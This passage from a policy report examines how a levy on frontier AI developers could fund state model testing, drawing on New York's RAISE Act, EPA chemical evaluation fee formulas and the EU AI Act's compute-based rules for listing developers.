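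The department will also have to separate the cost of the RAISE Act from the cost of DIGIT's other work. A release from the governor's office, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, describes DIGIT as a central authority for digital safety that will "first focus" on frontier developers. Suppose DIGIT eventually has 12 employees who cost $200,000 each, and nine of them work on the Act, for a direct cost of $1.8 million. If the whole office also spends $800,000 on rent, computers and administration, a fair estimate of the Act's indirect cost is three-quarters of that, or $600,000. Developers would owe $2.4 million of DIGIT's $3.2 million budget, and the state would need another source for the rest. As DIGIT takes on other tasks, it will be tempting to keep charging developers too much of the overhead, so they will want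 to see records of how its staff spend their time.

The Act is less clear on whether the attorney general's new unit can share the money. It refers to the expenses of "administering" the obligations without specifying whose. Suing developers is more naturally called enforcement, and the attorney general's office is separate from the department that sends the bills. The department would be wise to leave the unit's costs out unless the legislature clearly includes them.

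The state could plausibly charge developers for occasional tests of models already on the market, on the grounds that administering the Act sometimes requires them. The Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an official who doubts a published result may need to repeat the evaluation. This argument would not give DIGIT access to unreleased models. Its rulemaking power extends to additional reporting and publication requirements, and nothing in the Act obliges a developer to give the state access.

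### The Binghamton centre

New York has a testing programme, but it developed separately from the assessment. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the centre's 80 or so researchers will test whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results. They will use Empire AI's computers.

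The centre's reported $55 million consists of a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus, and a $25 million investment by the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). Binghamton University gives the same breakdown and describes the state's part as capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. Neither account mentions the RAISE assessment, and the Act does not mention the centre. The state announced the $55 million in January 2026, almost a year before the assessment takes effect, so none of that sum comes from the developers' payments.

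The centre has the people and computers to test models. Its researchers can probe a chatbot once it is on sale, but they need the developer's agreement to test it before then. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not give it access to unreleased models.

Some of the assessment could still reach Binghamton later. The Paypers reported that the centre will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If DIGIT paid for that help, it could reasonably count the fee as a cost of administering the Act and pass it on to developers. Tests before release would require a change in the law, though perhaps not a large one. The assessment covers whatever obligations the Act imposes, so the legislature could add a duty to submit models for testing without changing the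 sentence on payment. The department could then bill developers for administering that duty too, including what it paid the centre to run the tests.

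## How the United States charges chemical manufacturers for risk evaluations

New York still has to work out how to bill a group of companies when it isn't certain which companies belong to the group. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced the same problem with chemicals since 2018. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals, the EPA evaluates the risks of substances already on the market and charges their manufacturers part of the cost. The EPA's rules set exact formulas and deadlines, and it has had to rewrite them once.

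In 2016, Congress amended TSCA to let EPA charge for these evaluations and to require the agency to have at least 20 of them under way by the end of 2019. All the manufacturers of a chemical share one fixed fee for its evaluation. EPA (2018) set the fee at $1.35 million, and EPA (2024) raised it to $4,287,000. TSCA counts importers as manufacturers, which later caused much of the trouble with the fees.

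### How much of the cost companies pay

Taxpayers still pay for most of the work. EPA's fees may recover about, but no more than, 25% of what it spends each year on ordering tests, reviewing new chemicals, evaluating and regulating existing ones, and managing the information that companies submit. At first the fees also could not exceed $25 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). EPA estimated its annual costs at $80.2 million in 2018 and $146.8 million in 2024, so the amount it could aim to collect rose from about $20 million to $36.7 million.

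Because the 25% ceiling applies to the total, EPA can recover a larger share of some costs than of others. In 2024 EPA estimated that an evaluation costs about $8.5 million, so the fee covers half. The fee is that high partly because some work that counts toward the total, such as writing restrictions on dangerous chemicals, has no fee of its own.

In 2018 EPA expected an evaluation to cost only $3.9 million. It later acknowledged that it had based its early estimates on its spending before the 2016 amendments, and that it did not comprehensively analyse the cost of its new duties until 2021. An AI testing authority would also have little past spending on which to base its estimates, and its first fees could easily be too low. Scrutiny from the companies that pay can help correct estimates that are too high. In 2022 EPA proposed a fee of $5,081,000, based on annual costs of $181.9 million.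 After reviewing the comments and finding savings, it cut the cost estimate by 19% and lowered the fee.

Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing public money. EPA may collect them only in years when the appropriation for its chemical review programme is at least as large as in fiscal 2014, when the agency allocated $58.6 million to it. A levy that recovers part of the cost of AI testing could have the same condition, but it would protect public funding only by deterring cuts. If Congress cut its contribution anyway, the testing authority would lose the developers' money too.

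### From selection to the final list

Suppose EPA begins considering a solvent for evaluation in January and designates it a high-priority substance in December, which commits the agency to evaluating it. When it makes the designation, EPA also publishes a preliminary list of the manufacturers that may have to pay, in this example nine companies. EPA compiles such lists from five years of data, including the production reports that chemical companies file every four years, reports of toxic releases, customs records and commercial shipping data.

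Companies then have at least 30 days to respond. With some exceptions since 2024, anyone who has made or imported the solvent in the past five years must identify themselves, even if they are not on the preliminary list. A company that EPA listed by mistake can certify that it did not make the solvent in that period. One that has left the market can certify that it stopped before January and will not restart for five years. If one company comes off the list for each of these reasons, and three importers that EPA missed identify themselves, the list has ten names.

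Because of the January cutoff, a company that sees its name on the list in December cannot escape the fee by halting production for a few months. Many commenters had warned EPA about this tactic. Other manufacturers and members of the public can correct the list too.

EPA publishes the final list by the following June, no later than the final scope, which sets out what the evaluation will cover. Under the 2024 rule, the companies pay in two instalments of $2,143,500 each. The first is due 180 days after the final scope, in December, and the second a year later. The 2018 rule gave them 120 days to pay the whole fee. EPA assumes that an evaluation takes three and a half years, so it should receive all the money well before the evaluation ends.

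### Equal shares under the 2018 rule

In 2018 EPA divided the fee equally, except for a discount for small businesses, which it defines by number of employees. The rule uses F for the total fee, Mt for the number of manufacturers and Ms for the number of those that are small businesses. Each small business pays Ps and each of the other companies pays Po:

Ps = 0.2 × F ÷ Mt

Po = (F − Ms × Ps) ÷ (Mt − Ms)

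Suppose two of the solvent's ten manufacturers are small businesses. An equal share of the $1.35 million fee is $135,000, and each small business pays 20% of that, or $27,000. EPA still collects the full fee, so the other eight manufacturers split the remaining $1,296,000 and pay $162,000 each. EPA collects less only if every manufacturer is a small business. The total then falls by 80%, to $270,000 under the 2018 rule and $857,400 under the 2024 rule.

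Equal division requires no production data, and a company can estimate its bill once it knows how many others are on the list. But an importer that brought in a few drums of the solvent would owe as much as a company that made thousands of tons. Many industry commenters asked EPA to take production volume into account, and the 2024 rule does.

### Shares by production volume since 2024

Small businesses still pay Ps, calculated in the same way. The other companies report their average annual production over the previous three calendar years, and EPA ranks them from the lowest volume, which is number 1, to the highest. It then makes two calculations:

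Fo = F − Ms × Ps

N = 0.8 × (Mt − Ms), rounded to the nearest whole number

After the small businesses have paid, companies ranked N or higher divide 80% of the remaining fee equally, and those ranked below N divide the other 20% equally.

If the fee is $4,287,000, the two small businesses owe $85,740 each and the other eight companies owe the remaining $4,115,520. Eight times 0.8 is 6.4, which rounds to 6, so the companies ranked 6, 7 and 8 split 80% of that remainder equally and pay $1,097,472 each. The five ranked below them pay about $164,621 each. The middle column of the table applies the old formula to the new fee, to separate the effect of the new formula from the effect of the higher fee.

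| Manufacturers | 2018 formula, $1.35 million | 2018 formula, $4,287,000 | 2024 formula, $4,287,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small businesses | $27,000 each | $85,740 each | $85,740 each |
| Five with lower volumes | $162,000 each | $514,440 each | $164,621 each |
| Three with the highest volumes | $162,000 each | $514,440 each | $1,097,472 each |

The total fee more than tripled. The five lower-volume companies pay almost the same as before, while the three largest pay nearly seven times as much. Small businesses gained nothing from the new formula, because EPA calculates their discount from an equal share of the fee. They now pay a little over half as much as the five lower-volume companies, up from a sixth under the old formula.

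EPA describes the companies that pay most as the top 20%, but in this example they are three out of eight. With so few companies, rounding has a large effect. If the smallest of the five lower-volume companies leaves the list and the three largest keep their production unchanged, there are seven companies to rank. Seven times 0.8 is 5.6, which rounds to 6, so only the companies ranked 6 and 7 belong to the top group. These are the two largest, and each pays about $1,638,587, an increase of $541,000. The third-largest drops out of the top group, and its bill falls by about $934,000.

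A strictly proportional formula would avoid these jumps, but it could reveal trade secrets. A company that made 5 million pounds of the solvent and was billed for 10% of the fee could work out that the industry made 50 million pounds. If it had only two or three competitors, it might then guess how much each produced. Under the 2024 formula, its bill shows only which group it is in. EPA also divides the fee equally when a chemical has three or fewer manufacturers.

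One commenter suggested four volume bands, each with a set fee per company. EPA rejected the idea because the agency would have had to predict how many companies would fall into each band. If it expected ten companies in the top band and found six, it would collect too little. Dividing a fixed total among the companies on the list avoids that risk, as long as they pay.

### Paying as a group

Manufacturers can avoid EPA's formula by forming a consortium, a group that pays together and decides how to split the fee. If all of them join, EPA sends one invoice. They have 90 days from the final scope to notify EPA that they have formed one, up from 60 days under the 2018 rule. If they cannot agree on how to split the fee, EPA bills them separately.

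The calculation is more complicated when only some companies join a consortium. In a 2018 EPA example, ten manufacturers share a $100,000 fee. Five are in a consortium, and two of the five outside it are small businesses. The two small businesses pay $2,000 each, which leaves $96,000 for the other eight companies. The consortium owes $60,000 for its five members, and the other three companies owe $12,000 each. EPA gives no discount to small businesses inside the consortium. It says it can encourage the other members to offer one but has no authority to require it.

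Forming a consortium of all the manufacturers does not reduce the total fee, so one member can pay less than it would under EPA's formula only if another pays more. Companies therefore have little financial reason to join, although a group could agree to divide the fee more gradually than EPA's two tiers do. Joining also carries some risk, because each member remains individually responsible for payment until EPA receives the money.

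### The first lists in 2020

When EPA was writing the 2018 rule, some companies asked it to exclude manufacturers that produce a chemical only as a by-product or an impurity. EPA refused, saying its evaluations might cover those sources too. That was a reasonable argument about who contributes to the risk, but many of these manufacturers could not easily tell whether the rule applied to them.

The difficulty became clear in early 2020, when EPA prepared to bill the manufacturers of 20 high-priority chemicals. Because TSCA counts importers as manufacturers, a retailer that imported televisions could count as the manufacturer of a flame retardant in their plastic casings. It would have had to trace the chemical through its suppliers for every product it had imported in five years. A company could also count as a manufacturer if it produced a chemical unintentionally as a by-product or if the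 chemical was present only as a trace impurity. Any company that identified itself would pay as much as one that made the chemical in bulk, and any that failed to do so risked daily penalties.

In March 2020 EPA promised not to enforce part of its rule against importers of finished articles or companies that produced the chemicals as by-products or impurities. This "no action assurance" solved the immediate problem but left the duty in the rule. EPA proposed exemptions in 2021, revised them in 2022 and adopted them in 2024.

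The EPA rule now exempts six groups from the fee for an evaluation:

- importers of articles that contain the chemical
- companies that produce it as a by-product and do not use or sell it commercially
- companies that produce it as an impurity
- companies that make it as a non-isolated intermediate, a substance that exists only briefly within a production process
- companies that make small quantities solely for research and development
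- companies that make less than 2,500 pounds a year, unless every manufacturer is below that limit.

Companies in the first three groups do not have to identify themselves unless they appear on the preliminary list, in which case they must certify that they are exempt. This spares companies from investigating every product to prove that they owe no fee. The 2,500-pound exemption requires more evidence because production can vary from year to year. A company must have stayed below the limit for the past five years and expect to do so for the next five.

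EPA first proposed to exempt all by-products, but it narrowed the exemption because a company that sells a by-product clearly knows that it makes one. Some advocacy groups opposed any exemptions. EPA replied that, under TSCA, manufacturers "may" have to pay and the agency can consider their ability to do so. It added that exemptions do not reduce the amount it collects for an evaluation, because the remaining manufacturers cover the difference. This protects EPA's budget, but an overly generous exemption raises the fees of the companies that still have to pay.

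### Companies that stay silent or arrive late

A manufacturer that fails to identify itself when required violates TSCA. EPA treats each day after the payment deadline as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $38,114 a day as of January 2017. At that rate, five days of penalties would cost one of the lower-volume solvent companies more than its share of the fee. New York's penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. EPA can also penalise companies that falsely claim to have stopped production or that identify themselves but do not pay.

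Since 2024, EPA has been able to add a company to the final list after publishing it. But the formula uses only production volumes reported before publication, so it is unclear where EPA would rank a large manufacturer it discovered afterwards. Ranking that manufacturer among the smaller companies would reward it for not coming forward.

Companies that genuinely start production later pay nothing. If an eleventh manufacturer began making the solvent a year after the final list, it would benefit from an evaluation funded by its ten competitors. Industry groups complained about this "free ride" in 2018 and again before the 2024 rule. EPA answered that charging latecomers would require it to track the market for years, recalculate every invoice and issue refunds, and that the changes could reveal confidential information. EPA's objection is understandable when a newcomer would owe perhaps $160,000,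 although TSCA has separate rules for reimbursing companies that paid to produce test data. EPA has said it will monitor how many companies enter late and use the results when it next revises the fees.

Some companies asked to be allowed to return to the market after certifying that they had left, and offered to pay their share when they came back. EPA refused this too, so a company that certifies it has stopped and then resumes in the third year risks a penalty. Without the strict five-year promise, companies could wait to see how the evaluation turned out before deciding whether to pay for it.

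### Uneven income and an expiring law

EPA expected the 2018 rule to bring in about $20 million a year. The Congressional Research Service found that it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in most years from fiscal 2019 to 2024. The exception was fiscal 2021, when the first group of evaluations under the rule brought the total to $28.6 million. Over the six years, EPA received between $42 million and $56 million, not the $120 million it had expected. Its staff worked on the evaluations every year, but the manufacturers of each chemical paid only once. An AI authority that charged only when it began a test would have the same problem.

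The fees also depend on Congress renewing EPA's authority to charge them, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. EPA was late in publishing the final scopes for five chemicals, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Mark Duvall Quoted in Inside TSCA Regarding EPA’s Expiring Fee Authority*. The first instalment is due 180 days after the final scope, so if a scope was published after early April, the payment would fall due after the end of September. By June, EPA could no longer collect from the manufacturers of the five chemicals before the deadline, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). At the standard fee, the first instalments would come to about $10.7 million. EPA had been counting on new evaluations to raise its fee income to $26.2 million in fiscal 2026.

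On 2 September President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended the EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Both chambers had held hearings on longer renewals early in the year. The House draft would have extended the authority for ten years and the Senate draft until 30 September 2036, but Congress put off the wider changes to TSCA as the midterm elections approached. As of 12 November, a longer renewal was still possible before the new Congress took office, partly because the fees bring in revenue, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026).

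EPA can keep charging under the 2024 rule until 11 December. The rule provides for an inflation adjustment from 1 October 2026, so new evaluations may cost manufacturers somewhat more than $4,287,000. If EPA's power to charge fees expires, it will have to rely on appropriations alone. Losing the fees would be most damaging just as a new group of evaluations reached the payment stage.

### What carries over to AI

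Ten companies that make the same solvent can reasonably share the cost of evaluating it, because if EPA finds that the solvent damages the liver, the finding applies to all of them. Each frontier model has only one developer, so only the shared costs of AI testing resemble the cost of evaluating a chemical.

EPA's process for making the list would also suit a levy for shared costs. An AI authority could publish a preliminary list, invite corrections and require developers missing from it to identify themselves, although it would first need data as regular as EPA's production reports. Developers train frontier models deliberately, so few could say they did not know they were covered. The closest equivalent to a television importer would be a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Before the authority publishes its first list, legislators should decide whether such companies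 must pay. EPA's experience suggests that this is much easier than exempting them later.

EPA's volume formula would be less useful for AI developers, even if training compute replaced production volume. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each company's share can change most abruptly when few companies split the bill. With five developers, none of them small businesses, the two largest would together pay 80%, and one company joining or leaving could cost another millions of dollars. Late entrants would be easier to charge than in the chemical system if the levy were annual, because a company that entered the market after one year's bill would pay the next year's.

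TSCA has two closer parallels for the costs specific to one model. One is that a manufacturer can ask EPA to evaluate a chemical, perhaps to settle doubts about a product. The manufacturer pays the full actual cost, or half if the chemical was on EPA's 2014 list of candidates for assessment. It makes two payments based on an estimate, and EPA sends a final invoice once it knows what the work cost. A developer could pay for the test of its own model in the same way.

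The other parallel is EPA's review of new chemicals before they reach the market. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify EPA and pay $37,000, or $6,480 if it is a small business, and the review normally takes up to 90 days. Manufacturers argue that high fees discourage them from developing new chemicals, including safer replacements for old ones. EPA expected its 2018 fees to reduce the number of notices by 20%, though it did not expect an equal drop in new chemicals on the market, since only about 57% of those it reviewed had ever been sold. Testing a frontier model costs much more than $37,000, so a charge for each test is safer when testing is compulsory, because developers could otherwise avoid the charge by skipping the test.

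If EPA misses its deadline for reviewing a new chemical, it must refund the fee in full unless the company caused the delay. This protects companies from paying for late reviews, but a similar rule would be risky for AI testing. An evaluator that was short of staff would miss more deadlines, lose more fees and have even less money for hiring. Funding the permanent team through the general levy would limit the damage, because the refund would then cover only the extra cost of testing the delayed model.

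## How AI developers are identified and listed

Without anything like EPA's production reports, an AI levy authority would need a legal test that it could check and a way to find companies that do not come forward. The European Union's AI Act has rules for both. The Act uses these rules to decide which developers must assess and reduce their models' risks, not to charge developers, but a levy could copy many of the rules.

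### What a law can measure

A law can list a company based on its training compute, revenue, AI spending or the capability of its models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The developer knows this figure better than anyone, because it knows how many chips it used and for how long. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips (N) by the running time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed in use (U):

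C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed. The total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a fifth of New York's.

The other method, which suits some large language models, multiplies the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the result is about 2.0 × 10^25. An authority could ask for both estimates and investigate if they differed widely. It could also check the number of chips and hours against cloud invoices, purchase records and electricity bills.

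These checks work less well near the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if it passes 10^25, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the total had passed that level.

Developers can also reduce the compute count through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate its private training data, even data that the developer later discarded, but not the compute that trained the larger model. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it in-house and sell a distilled version that took 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. New York's compute test is harder to avoid this way because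 it covers a company that has trained a large enough model, even if the company never sells that model.

Revenue is easier to verify because auditors and tax authorities already examine it, and publicly traded companies publish it. But the figure can depend on how a company sells its models. Suppose customers pay $520 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is above New York's $500 million threshold if its accounts show the full price, but only $416 million if they show just its share. A developer near the threshold might also delay a large contract until January or move sales to a related company, though New York counts affiliates' revenue to prevent the latter.

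Some American bills have used the cost of computing power instead, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The authority can check this cost by comparing the developer's ledgers with suppliers' invoices. The 30-day training run above used 14.4 million chip-hours. A company that rented the chips at $2 an hour would have spent $28.8 million, while one that owned them might record $1.20 an hour, or about $17.3 million. If the threshold were $25 million, only the renter would be listed, although both had trained the same model. The law could set a standard price for each type of chip, but officials would have to keep updating it. A test based on all AI spending would also count salaries and failed experiments, but companies would have more freedom to decide which spending to label as AI.

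Capability is the closest of these measures to what the authority wants to know, but nobody knows it reliably until someone has tested the model. The developer will have early results from its own tests, but it could make the model look weaker by testing it with poor scaffolding. The authority could run its own tests, but it would have to pay for them before it knew which developers should be charged the levy.

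Experts have not found an easy substitute for compute in categorising models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop practical methods. The guidelines that drew on this work still rely mainly on compute, though they describe it as an "imperfect proxy" for capability and leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

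Compute is probably the best main test for a levy, because developers can estimate it before training starts. The authority could then use a capability test to add the few developers that the compute test misses.

### How companies get onto the list

New York relies on developers to identify themselves, which requires little of the authority and can reveal a developer before anyone outside the company knows about its model. This fails when a company misreads the threshold or stays silent in the hope that nobody will notice. An authority with the power to designate developers can list such a company anyway, but it has to gather evidence, hear the company's objections and perhaps defend its decision in court.

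The evidence will often have to come from outside the company. Public databases contain estimates of many models' training compute based on published details, but developers often leave those details out. If a database lists a model at 1.2 × 10^25 operations and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 6 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25. That estimate would justify sending the developer a formal question, but not charging it the levy.

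Cloud providers know which customers rent thousands of chips, but they may not know whether a customer is training a model or running a chatbot for millions of people. A developer with its own data centres may not appear in their records. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power. CSIS notes that the current California and New York laws apply only to developers, so a levy law would need its own reporting duty for cloud providers.

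A release announced under a new name is not always a new model. The European Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as one model. It acknowledges that identifying a new model may require technical details that are not public.

Missing documents can also help identify companies worth questioning. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including many trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, to publish a summary of their training data. As enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, counted the published and missing summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab also criticized some developers, including Google, for using one document for a whole family of models, which makes it hard to match the document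 to a model.

On 29 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined its informal talks. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent separate requests about safety and security to other developers, which it did not name. A levy authority could similarly draw up a broad list of known developers and require each to report its largest training run. Most would owe nothing, but the authority could use the reports to identify those that did.

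Employees and customers may have information that public sources lack. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report that model's developer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and others that the Commission finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can change that threshold as technology improves.

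The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer will usually have to do this before it finishes training, because it plans its computing power in advance. The developer in the earlier example would know that it would pass 10^25 once it planned to use 20,000 chips, so the two weeks would start then. The notification must include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it.

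The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that the model will be much weaker than the leading ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the category depends on the risks the model would pose without them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

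If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

Developers should also have to pay the levy during a dispute, since otherwise they would all have a reason to object. The authority could hold the disputed money in a separate account until it decided.

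The Commission can designate a model for two reasons, which determine when the developer's duties start. If the developer should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties date from when the model met the test. If the model did not meet the compute test but is as capable or influential as those that did, the duties start when the Commission informs the developer. A levy authority could use the same distinction to decide how far back to charge. A company that hid a large training run would owe the levy from the day the run crossed the threshold. A company listed because of its model's unexpected capability would owe nothing for the period before the decision, since it could not have known it would have to pay.

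The European Commission explained in 2025 that the criteria for designations based on capability or impact include capability evaluations, the number of users, how well the model scales and what tools it can use. An independent scientific panel of 60 experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

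An internal Commission document gave low priority to further rules refining the criteria, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can designate models without those rules, but developers will find it harder to predict which models it will choose.

The developer of a model designated for its capability or impact can ask the Commission to reconsider once six months have passed since the designation. It must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no similar right to a developer that notified the Commission and failed to show that its model was an exception. But the Commission says its decision in such a case may set conditions for a later review.

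### The published list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of late November 2026, almost 16 months after the article took effect, the Commission appears not to have published one, though the Act sets no deadline for the first list.

The list may still be incomplete when it appears, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. A version released now could have the same deadline if it comes from an older pre-training run.

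The Act requires the list to name models but does not specify what else it must contain. It also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, which could be difficult when a developer has notified the Commission of a model it has not announced. Naming the model would reveal the developer's plans, but omitting it would make the list incomplete. A levy authority could avoid this problem by listing companies instead of models, so the public would learn which companies had to pay but not what they were training.

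### Hard cases

A laboratory can train very large models while earning almost nothing. New York would not count a laboratory with $3 billion from investors but only $20 million in revenue as a large frontier developer, however much compute it used. The EU would cover the laboratory's model once the model was on the market. Testing that model would cost as much as testing one from a profitable company, so a levy should not use revenue to decide who is on the list. The authority could still consider the laboratory's low revenue when setting its share of the levy.

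Joint ventures are harder to assess against a revenue threshold. Suppose two companies, one with revenue of $2 billion and the other with $300 million, each own half of a venture that has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million a year. The group's revenue is $2.4 billion, far above New York's threshold, if both parents count as affiliates, but only $100 million if neither does. Definitions of an affiliate usually depend on control, and it may be unclear whether either parent controls a venture they own equally. A levy law could settle the question by counting the revenue of any company that owns at least a quarter of a developer.

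The EU instead holds responsible the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. If one company hires another to develop a model and then sells the model under its own name, the hiring company is responsible. In a consortium, the responsible party is usually the coordinator, which might have little money of its own. A levy could make every member liable, as the EPA does with its consortia.

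Splitting training between two subsidiaries does not keep a developer below a compute threshold if they later merge the models. In the EU, two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations count as one model of 1.2 × 10^25 after the merger. A developer outside the EU can avoid responsibility by clearly excluding use of its model there. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes responsible for the model. Under a levy with the same rule, the authority could bill a company that had never trained a large model.

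Another difficult case is a company that retrains someone else's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The Commission generally holds the company responsible for the new version if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25, so a company that used 1.2 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

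The result can change if the company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company that used 5 × 10^24 would now be above the limit, although its work was the same. This gives companies a reason to find out the original figure, but it also means the original developer can affect another company's liability by keeping the figure secret. A levy authority that knew the figure could tell the company whether it was above the limit.

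The Commission says few retrained models currently exceed the one-third limit. That makes the limit convenient for a levy, because it keeps thousands of small companies off the list. It is less suitable for deciding which models to test, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less retraining.

Some companies use models internally without releasing them. In the EU, this counts as putting a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans would be covered, but a laboratory that used one only for scientific research would not. If an AI company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot, coverage depends on whether the model is essential to the chatbot. A levy for testing before release could reasonably charge that company for shared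 costs, because it may release the model later and the evaluators have to be ready. The levy could charge for testing the model itself once the company planned a release.

The last difficulty is that a capable model may be trained below the threshold. The Commission does not expect developers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so it has to discover an unusually capable one through its own work, an alert from the panel or a complaint. New York's law has no equivalent way to add the developer of such a model. A levy authority could designate the developer and collect its contribution even after the model was on sale, but by then it would be too late to test the model before release. To reduce that risk, developers could report early test results, without having to pay the levy, once they passed a lower threshold, perhaps 3 × 10^24 operations.

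### Updating the list and correcting mistakes

A levy based on past training needs a rule for removing companies from the list. Without one, a company that trained a large model in 2026 would still be listed in 2036, even if it had stopped developing AI years earlier. The law could keep only companies that have trained or offered a qualifying model in the past three years. A company that left the list and then started another large training run would have to register again.

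The threshold needs regular review. As computing power becomes cheaper, more companies will train models using more than any fixed number of operations, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a developer could argue that an older threshold no longer identifies the leading models. A levy authority could review the threshold every year and announce changes before the next billing period. The authority should avoid mid-year changes, because removing two companies in June would raise the other companies' bills after they had set their budgets.

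The authority could use an annual timetable modelled on EPA's process, with companies reporting their figures in September and the authority publishing a preliminary list in October and the final one in December. It would also need to add companies during the year, because a developer that started its first large training run in January could release the model before the next list appeared. The evaluators would need to know about that developer well before the release.

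Even a careful authority will sometimes charge a company that owes nothing or miss one that should pay. Suppose five developers should split the cost of the $50 million testing programme equally, at $10 million each, but the authority wrongly adds a sixth. Each company then pays about $8.3 million. To correct the mistake, the authority has to refund the sixth company and collect about $1.7 million more from each of the others. If six developers should pay and the authority misses one, the other five each pay about $1.7 million too much.

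Wrongly billing a company and failing to bill one involve similar amounts of money, but the authority is much more likely to hear about the first mistake. A company wrongly billed $8.3 million will complain, while one that was missed has no reason to mention it, and its competitors may not know how much compute it used. The authority therefore needs staff to look for missing companies, as well as a procedure for appeals. Publishing the list would help, because developers that pay could report a competitor whose name was missing.

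The authority should refund a wrongly charged company with interest, ideally from a reserve so that the company does not have to wait for others to pay. A company left off the list by mistake can pay its share later, and the authority can use the money to reduce the other companies' next bills. But if that company released its model while it was off the list, the public may have been using an untested model for months.

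## Levies divided by formula in other industries

Once an authority has a complete list of payers, it still has to divide the cost among them, and the companies may challenge the result in court. The EU charges the largest online platforms by their number of users, while the United States charges tobacco companies by market share and telephone companies by revenue. In 2025 courts ruled on the platform and telephone charges, and their reasoning affects how legislators should write a levy on AI developers.

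### Online platforms in the European Union

The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and Article 43 of the act makes their providers cover the cost. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's cost and collects the money in advance. For 2027 it expects to spend €40.4 million on up to 270 staff and €18.2 million on other items such as software and outside experts, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026).

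The cost base excludes some of the Commission's work under the DSA, such as monitoring national laws and writing general guidance. The EU's ordinary budget paid for this work, which cost about €3.6 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

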